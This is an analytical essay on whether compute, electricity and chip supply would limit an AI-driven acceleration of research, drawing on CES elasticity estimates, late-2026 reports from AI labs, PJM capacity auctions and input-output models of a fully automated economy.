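Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to an AI model will improve it. They have to train models with and without the change and compare the results, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on the final training runs of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product.

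A million automated researchers could choose their experiments more carefully than today's staff, but they would still share the same chips. Each new improvement also takes more experiments to find than the last. Once the researchers were using the chips as well as possible, progress would therefore slow.

The CES formula can quantify this objection. Here the two inputs are research labour and compute, and the output is the pace at which AI software improves. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson gave both inputs equal weight and calculated the fastest possible pace with today's compute. The last column of the table gives his results, and the middle columns apply the same formula to large but finite amounts of labour. All figures are multiples of today's pace.

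| σ between research labour and compute | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

With the estimates of σ from the wider economy, the maximum pace of software progress could be anywhere from about 2 to 100 times today's. AI companies would make ten years of progress in five years at twice today's pace, or in about five weeks at 100 times.

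### Reasons to expect a weaker limit

Davidson thinks σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than nearly all the estimates from the wider economy. One reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. The number of experiments then grows as research advances, even with a fixed number of chips.

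Researchers could also change their methods. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and tune every part of the software. They could also concentrate on improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools for a finished model to use. Only one of these routes has to work. People in the wider economy may take years to adapt their methods to a new mix of inputs, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might need only days or weeks. That seems plausible for planning and programming, but less so if testing the new methods requires long experiments.

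He also mentions an extreme case in which AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that labour replaces compute entirely. This example is weak because AI researchers also run on chips.

The estimates from the wider economy measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if everyone were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. With σ at 0.71, even unlimited ordinary labour could achieve only about the same sixfold increase.

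The data also cover too narrow a range of inputs to distinguish a σ of 0.83 from one of 1, although the two give very different results with 100,000 times the labour.

These points are good reasons to distrust the low estimates, but they do not establish a high one. To support a high estimate, Davidson relies mostly on his judgement that a maximum pace below 10 times today's is implausible, and that one below 30 times is somewhat implausible. He formed this view by thinking through what abundant researchers could do and by talking to people in the field. He accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower maximum. Overall, he estimates a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could do as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

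### Experiments at the largest scale

Algorithms that reduce the compute needed for experiments help less if researchers have to test their ideas on models close in size to the largest ones. Suppose each such test takes 1% of a company's compute. The company can then run at most 100 at a time. Better algorithms don't raise this limit, because the company uses the gains in efficiency to make its largest models more capable.

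Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore now run fewer experiments near the largest scale, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is strong evidence against fixed proportions between labour and large experiments, but weaker evidence against a σ of, say, 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew over those years, which could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

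Compute could also limit the use of new algorithms after researchers have found them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T)·T,

where C is an AI system's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the company gets more compute. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work better at a fixed size, much as expensive oil gave engineers a reason to save energy.

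Time is a separate constraint. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) notes that many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or other new technology can shorten each one. Researchers also need each other's results to avoid duplicating work. Automated research could still accelerate indefinitely if methods for dividing and combining the work improved quickly enough. If they improved slowly, growth would be faster than today but would not keep accelerating. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly these methods improve.

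### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages.

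The baseline version uses labour and the raw amount of research compute as inputs. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ is 2.58. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and fixed compute would not cap the pace of progress.

The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as expected if nothing else could replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

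Each estimate is more than two standard errors away from 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Compute prices fell while wages, staff numbers and model sizes all rose, so companies may have bought more compute per researcher because it was cheap, or because larger models needed larger experiments. The four companies followed similar paths, which leaves little variation to separate these explanations. Whitfill and Wu note that if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change its estimate, but the estimate changes completely.

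The second version has an even more serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments is therefore constant by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation they estimate, which leaves little variation for relative prices to explain. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs, although the two figures may define training differently. An error in the ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

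The value of σ matters so much because it changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate

θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ,

where A is the quality of existing algorithms and θ is a constant. F is a CES function of research compute K and labour L. The exponent φ measures how existing progress affects further progress, and λ is lower when researchers working side by side get in each other's way. Once research is automated, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows along with A. With compute fixed, growth in A then explodes under these conditions, where γ is the weight on compute:

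| σ | Condition for an explosion | Left side if φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)·λ > 1 | 0.85 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 |

With these example values, an explosion happens only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the growing number of AI researchers eventually stops mattering, and φ alone would have to exceed 1 for an explosion. But if φ exceeded 1, a constant team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. These conditions describe the long run. The table of maximum speeds indicates that software progress could still become 10 or 30 times as fast before a σ slightly below 1 held it back.

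### When better AI pays for more compute

The discussion so far has treated compute as fixed, but AI that raises output also raises the money available for chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

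Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI with a matrix of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage increase in additions to one stock, such as chips, when another stock, such as algorithmic knowledge, grows by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

A simple case has only two stocks, algorithms and chips. A 1% increase in either stock raises additions to that stock by 0.5% and additions to the other by 0.4%. If both stocks grow by 1%, additions to each rise by only 0.9%, so growth slows. If the effect on the other stock is 0.6% instead, additions rise by 1.1% and growth accelerates. In both cases, the growth of either stock would slow if the other were fixed. Research that would slow down with fixed compute can therefore accelerate if it helps pay for more.

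In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. They found that bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The speed of automation also determined whether growth exploded in Jones and Tonetti's model. The simulation therefore shows that sufficiently rapid automation can overcome bottlenecks, but not that the bottlenecks are weak.

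### How strong the loop is now

Software research is not yet fully automated, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is enough for progress to keep accelerating. They set aside the economic loops, which they expect to be slower, and multiply three elasticities:

- how much algorithms improve, over time, when research effort rises by 1%
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
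- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve by 1%

Progress keeps accelerating without further growth in human labour or compute if the product is above 1.

The calibration measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the first elasticity is about 1. Raising a model's score by one ECI point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by more than 15%.

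Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Staff at Anthropic later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Total research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because research needs compute as well. They conclude that the loop is still too weak but is getting stronger. Including the economic loops would lower the threshold.

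This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold improvement a year but also list one of tenfold. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But research effort has recently grown faster than the calibration assumes, which would raise the threshold unless algorithms have also improved faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

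A second calculation in the paper reintroduces compute. Estimates from 2023 imply that one more ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The gain in total research effort is this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For the gain to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half if the figure is 30%, and nearly all of the spending if it is 15%. As AI researchers become abundant, the share shrinks and the loop weakens if σ between AI labour and experiments is below 1, while the share grows and the loop strengthens if σ is above 1.

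Improvements may also come in spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. Further gains would have to come from the other process.

### Evidence from late 2026

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. The finding comes from a safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Gemini 4 Argon*. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the main figures. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people were still involved in about 88% of code changes. An internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091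 before. This 30% increase was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

The report is evidence that writing code was not the main constraint on DeepMind's research. It can't show whether compute was, because people still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs failed. The assessment of research speed also drew on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

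DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in a Financial Times interview in late November. He attributed faster development and recent performance gains to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. DeepMind had released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, since the October report, so both statements could be true. But Kavukcuoglu did not say how large the effect was, as unwire.hk noted in *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026). Compute was not fixed either, since Google's parent company was spending about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other investments.

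The strongest sign of acceleration is that OpenAI's pretraining losses fell much faster in 2026 than before. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

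The faster fall in loss does not mean that AI researchers overcame a shortage of compute. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Mowshowitz also points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Part of the acceleration may therefore reflect a return to pretraining after a long pause.

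The evaluation organisation METR has studied Anthropic from the inside. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check the claim about bottlenecks because Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version.

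If METR is right, AI labour can already speed up research considerably. But research speed could double at every σ in Davidson's table, even with compute fixed, and compute was growing. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020.

Public contests to train small models as quickly as possible come closer to a fixed-compute test, because the contestants use the same hardware. In August, METR examined the records for two of these contests, nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). Both records include contributions from AI, but neither showed a clear acceleration, which METR found puzzling. Experiments on such small models use little compute, so a shortage of it is an unlikely explanation. The contests may instead have been running out of easy improvements.

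OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher it surveyed at the company would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. This measures the value of coding agents only at today's quantities. Estimating σ would also require knowing how much more compute researchers would give up for ten or a hundred times as many agents.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI labour to keep the cost down. Companies can also vary AI labour far more than they can vary the number of staff, and a hundredfold increase would reveal differences in σ that a doubling would not.

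## Electricity and chips for data centres

AI companies keep buying more compute. How much their money buys depends on a chain of suppliers, some of which can expand in months while others need most of a decade. A shortage can therefore be a hard bottleneck over one year but a soft one over five.

### From the chip factory to the grid

An AI chip starts in a fabrication plant, or fab, which prints circuits on silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips and has told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build. The processor then goes through advanced packaging, which joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC estimated in 2023 that it needed about a year and a half to expand packaging enough to meet demand. SK hynix, the largest maker of HBM, began building a new memory plant in April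 2024 and planned to finish it in November 2025, but would still have to raise output after that.

The finished chips need a building with power and cooling, which takes around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The power often comes from a plant with gas turbines and passes through transformers that change its voltage. *The Great Power Up*, an overview by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that waits for large transformers have grown from months to years and that turbines are even scarcer. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* mentions a multiyear backlog of turbine orders.

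The median new American power plant waited 55 months to connect to the grid in 2023, compared with less than 20 in 2005, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). The International Energy Agency estimates that new transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.

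| Input | Typical wait for new capacity |
|---|---|
| Chip fab | 2 to 3 years |
| Advanced packaging | About 1.5 years |
| Memory plant | About 2 years |
| Data-centre building | About 2 years |
| Large transformer | Years, up from months |
| Gas turbine | Several years |
| Grid connection for a power plant | About 4.6 years |
| Transmission line | 4 to 8 years |

A company that orders everything for a data centre at once waits only as long as the slowest item takes. If the building is ready in two years and the power arrives after four and a half, electricity is the bottleneck for the last two and a half years.

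### The slowest-input rule

A common rule of thumb holds that compute can grow only as fast as its slowest input. A teaching calculator from Stanford expresses it as

growth of supply = min(chips, memory, energy, networks).

Its default growth rates are 45% a year for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth, 15% for energy and 35% for network connections. Energy would therefore limit compute growth to 15% a year, while demand grows by 310%.

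The rule fails even if the inputs combine in fixed proportions, because output then depends on which input is scarcest, not on which grows most slowly. Suppose there is enough power today for twice as many chips. If chips grow by 45% a year and power by 15%, compute grows by 45% a year for about three years before power begins to limit it. Hardware also becomes more energy-efficient, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so 15% more electricity could support about 60% more compute.

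Data centres have grown much faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten months. These rates equal growth of about 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year. AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, so its consumption can multiply for a while even if total supply hardly grows.

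The calculator also leaves out prices, redesign and investment. Higher prices move existing supplies from other buyers to AI companies. Engineers can redesign a data centre to use less of whatever is scarce. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate that the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts (GW) if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by only 0.25%. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

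Investment matters most over longer periods. According to the Stanford page, suppliers in the scarcest layer can charge the most, but in the calculator those profits don't fund new capacity. The slowest-input rule is therefore a better guide to the first months after a jump in demand than to the following years.

### The packaging shortage of 2023

Demand for Nvidia's AI chips surged after the release of ChatGPT. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the shortage was in packaging, not the chips themselves. The company could meet only about 80% of its customers' needs, and he expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and set out to double it again in 2025. Because demand kept growing, the shortage lasted longer than Liu had expected, even though packaging output grew to several times its original volume.

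Nvidia's accounts show roughly what the extra spending bought. The figures cover the whole company, in billions of dollars, for financial years ending in January.

| Year | Sales | Cost of the products sold | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27.0 | 11.6 | 57% |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 16.6 | 73% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 32.6 | 75% |

In the first year of the boom, Nvidia's customers spent $33.9 billion more than the year before. At Nvidia's earlier margin, the extra products would have cost only $11.6 billion. The other two-thirds of the increase went into a higher markup. That share falls to about 40% if the comparison uses Nvidia's 2022 margin, which is fairer because write-offs of unsold stock depressed the 2023 margin. The following year, spending rose by another $69.6 billion, of which only about 16% went into a further rise in the markup and the rest paid for more products.

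The pattern fits a bottleneck that was hard at first and softened within about two years, but the higher markup reflects more than scarcity. Nvidia's newer chips did far more computing for each dollar of manufacturing cost, so buyers were partly paying for a better product. The margin also stayed high after packaging capacity expanded, which suggests that weak competition mattered.

Buyers of leading AI supercomputers got more computing for their money even as the systems became more expensive. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of these systems doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year, so performance grew about 2.5-fold for each doubling of cost.

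### Seven times the payments, 1% more capacity

Electricity has responded much less. PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves more than 67 million people in an area that includes Chicago, New Jersey and much of Virginia's data-centre industry. It holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have capacity available in a future year. They receive a daily payment for each megawatt (MW), on top of what they earn from selling electricity.

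The table uses figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Delivery years begin in June, and the last column includes plants that owners plan to have ready by then.

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total payments | Generating capacity in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $29 | $2.2 billion | 191,133 MW |
| 2025/26 | $270 | $14.7 billion | 186,134 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329 | $16.1 billion | 187,022 MW |
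| 2027/28 | $333 | $16.4 billion | 191,581 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325 | $16.4 billion | 193,379 MW |

PJM's annual payments for capacity rose more than sevenfold, while generating capacity grew by 1.2%. At the 2024/25 price, 1.2% more capacity would have cost about $26 million a year, but payments rose by $14.2 billion, so almost all of the increase came from higher prices. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW in the latest auction, or 0.4% of the capacity that PJM bought. PJM was still 6,831 MW short of its reliability target, which means smaller reserves and a higher risk of shortages.

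These totals somewhat exaggerate the extra cost, though not by nearly enough to explain a sevenfold increase. About $2.5 billion of the latest figure comes from the Dominion zone in Virginia, which arranged its capacity outside the auction until 2025/26. Some utilities also own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price. Higher payments may have kept old plants open, although coal plants offered about 3,500 MW less in the latest auction than in the one before.

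A price cap held down payments in the last three auctions. PJM simulated the latest one without the cap and found that buyers would have paid $13.3 billion more for an additional 77 MW, or about $173 million per extra megawatt. However, the simulation reused offers made under the cap. PJM also held the auction only about 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more, so few developers could have built a new plant in time at any price. PJM warns that the cap can reduce investment, so although it limits absorption now, it may also delay the expansion that would end the shortage.

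PJM (2025) reported in July that more than 46,000 MW of approved power projects remained unbuilt, and blamed permits, supply chains and changing costs. Works in Progress puts more weight on the approval queue, and reports that if 30% of the renewable projects in it had been connected, the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less. Both accounts can be true, but faster approvals would help only if developers could then get equipment and permits.

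Data centres account for only part of the increase. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, explains that markets like PJM's pay for capacity according to forecasts, so expected data centres can raise bills before anyone builds them. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor's finding that data centres contributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in the region's wholesale electricity prices in the year to early 2026. Texas relies less on forecasts, and its prices rose much less despite a data-centre boom.

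### Why AI companies can outbid other users

Higher electricity prices matter far more to other industries than to AI companies. Utility Dive quotes an estimate that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer will rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028.

Such a charge is minor for a data centre. Epoch AI models a typical 1 GW site that costs $8.5 billion a year, including the annualised cost of its chips. It assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. PJM's capacity price of $325 per megawatt per day adds up to about $119,000 per megawatt a year, or 1.4% of the site's annual cost per megawatt.

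If the chips are installed but have no power, each month of delay wastes about $660 million, more than the cost of paying double for electricity for a whole year.

Companies generate their own power when the grid connection is late. According to Works in Progress, xAI's first data centre in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, also planned to start with on-site gas and connect to the grid later. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering off-grid power, although grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable.

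Unlike most of PJM's extra payments, investment in on-site generation buys working equipment. But while turbine makers have a backlog, a data centre that buys a turbine may make a utility wait longer for one, much as Germany's extra gas in 2022 was partly diverted from other buyers. On-site generation makes electricity a soft bottleneck for a single company almost at once, but it does so for the country only when manufacturers make more turbines.

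Equipment prices are no more likely than electricity prices to deter AI companies. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of a data centre's capital cost and transformers for about 5%, according to figures from the research firm Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. If the prices of all three doubled, the site would cost about 11% more to build. Getting the equipment on time is harder than paying for it. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers were so difficult to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

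### Does power limit American AI?

In December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Ostrovsky similarly writes in his July 2026 overview that American power supply will "probably" keep up, because companies willing to pay for the chips will also pay for the power. He writes that, on current trends, American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade, compared with the average of 120 GW that all of American industry used in 2025. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* concludes that even a huge national project could find enough power that chips would limit it more for a while.

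The opposing case relies on grid delays. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a severe near-term shortage. Works in Progress calls electricity the main bottleneck but agrees with Epoch AI that the United States has enough energy. It says the difficulty is getting the energy to the data centres.

Developers often can't pay for an earlier grid connection, which is the strongest part of this case. Grid operators handle requests on a first-come, first-served basis and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue, so a data centre worth billions can wait behind projects that nobody will ever build. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue. Under the present rules, the high value of power to AI companies doesn't help them get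 connected, so the bottleneck is harder than the cost of new plants would suggest.

However, the size of the queue is poor evidence of how much power is missing. By October 2025, data centres had asked to connect 143.5 GW to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW, but many of these requests were speculative or duplicates. The size of the largest data centre has also kept doubling every ten months, so companies have found ways around the delays, at least at their largest sites, though nobody knows how much faster these sites would have grown with prompt connections.

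Much of the disagreement is about timing. A new transmission line can't be built in time for a data centre due to open next year, however much the company spends, so the company has to find spare capacity, use its own turbines or move elsewhere. Over five years, the typical new plant can get through the grid connection queue and manufacturers can expand. Epoch AI's argument from costs is convincing over the longer period, provided that regulators allow faster connections or companies can keep avoiding the grid.

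### Prices and income in a long-run energy model

The small share of electricity in AI's costs also helps to explain a result from Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*. They added an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates markets for energy and land over several decades. AI's electricity use in year t is

E(t) = S(t)·γ(t),

where S is the amount of computing that people demand and γ is the electricity needed for each unit of it. With γ fixed, American AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 and 830 by 2050, when they account for roughly 10% of the country's electricity. The 2030 figure equals average use of 48 GW, about half of the 100 GW in Ostrovsky's extrapolation.

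Kim and colleagues then varied how strongly demand responds to price. Their baseline price elasticity of −0.7 means that a 1% increase in the price of AI computing reduces its use by 0.7%. When they used −0.2 or −1.2 instead, electricity use changed by less than 5%, and they concluded that price-based policies have limited effect.

These elasticities are assumptions, not measurements of how AI users behave, and the result mostly reflects how little the price of AI computing moved in the simulation. Changing the elasticity from −0.7 to −1.2 alters demand by 5% only if the price has moved by about 10%. Epoch AI's cost figures make small price movements plausible. If electricity is 7% of the cost of AI computing, doubling its price makes the computing about 7% more expensive, which lowers use by about 1% with an elasticity of −0.2 and by 8% with −1.2. High electricity prices would therefore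 do little to curb AI's demand for electricity, and other users would have to make most of the cuts until supply expanded.

Income had a much larger effect. When Kim and colleagues raised the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5, mid-century electricity use was about 150% higher. The elasticity would matter even more during AI-driven growth. At 2.5, economic growth of 2% a year raises demand for AI computing by about 5% a year, and growth of 10% raises it by about 27%.

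The model leaves out local grid constraints, so it can't settle the dispute about connection delays. It does show that a rapid fall in γ could offset the growth in demand, although electricity use in that case dropped to levels that Kim and colleagues considered implausibly low.

### Abundant power and scarce chips at Horinger

China, by contrast, has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. It added more than 500 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to Mint's *Is cheap energy the key to China gaining AI supremacy?*, bringing its total to more than twice that of the United States. American export restrictions limit its access to the most advanced chips, and its own manufacturers make far fewer.

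In November 2026, Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Its researchers used satellite images to estimate the site's cooling capacity, and from that its power use and number of chips. They found that the site had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the power for its computing equipment at 170 MW, and its capital cost at $6.4 billion.

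Plentiful electricity can partly compensate for less efficient chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Huawei's, so with equal power a Chinese site using Huawei's chips would have 40% as much compute. Using 2.5 times the power would close that gap, but only if there were enough chips. Epoch AI expects that by early 2028 power at Horinger will roughly double and compute will rise by 74%.

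A single site can't show how much compute China has in total, but Epoch AI's work on Huawei's supply chain supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main constraint. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026. That gap is projected to narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory widens from nearly 3 times to 9. Together, these figures give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei would thus overcome most of its relative memory shortage but only halve its total disadvantage, because chip performance would have become the tighter limit.

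## Factories that build factories in a fully automated economy

A memory-chip plant needs machine tools, steel and electricity, and the firms that supply these need one another's products. All of them also need workers, whose number grows slowly however much the economy invests. If robots and AI systems did all the work, the economy could produce more of them as it does other goods. Growth would then depend on how quickly mines, factories and power stations could together produce more of themselves.

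Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated that speed in the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The main calculation assumes that every industry keeps using its inputs in today's proportions, so σ is zero. The economy could still double about once a year, because every input is reproducible.

### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity and ore. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

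Growth calculations need three such tables, or matrices. An entry in the first, A, is the value of one good that an industry uses up in making a dollar's worth of its own product. The capital matrix, B, gives the machinery and buildings of each type that the industry must own to produce a dollar's worth a year. The third, D, gives the yearly spending needed to replace worn-out capital. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

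x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x,

where x is the list of the industries' outputs. The terms on the right are the goods that industries use up, the replacements for worn-out capital and the additions to capital. Only one value of g balances the equation with positive output in every industry. It is the fastest rate the economy can sustain, and economists name it after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow at that rate.

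A two-industry economy is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose it produces only machinery and electricity:

- Making 1 unit of machinery uses 0.2 units of electricity.
- Making 1 unit of machinery a year takes 1 unit of installed machinery.
- Generating 1 unit of electricity a year takes 5 units of installed machinery.
- A tenth of all machinery wears out each year.

If machinery output is m, electricity output has to be 0.2m. The factories need m units of installed machinery, and the power stations need 5 × 0.2m, which is also m. Each year's output must therefore cover wear and growth on a stock of 2m:

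m = (0.1 + g)·2m, so g = 0.4.

Growth compounds continuously in these models, so a rate of 0.4 a year means doubling in 1.7 years. If electricity took 10 units of machinery instead of 5, the stock would be 3m and the growth rate would fall to 0.23.

### Growth rates for the United States

Binder solved the same problem for 398 American industries, using 2017 government tables. The calculation assumes full automation but otherwise unchanged technology. It adds the roads, water systems and public power stations that private firms depend on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

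The table gives the maximum growth rates per year as Binder adds more realistic assumptions. Round-the-clock operation still allows for maintenance.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Equipment runs as much as today | Equipment runs round the clock | Doubling time, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and compute at their estimated cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
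| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installing capital | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

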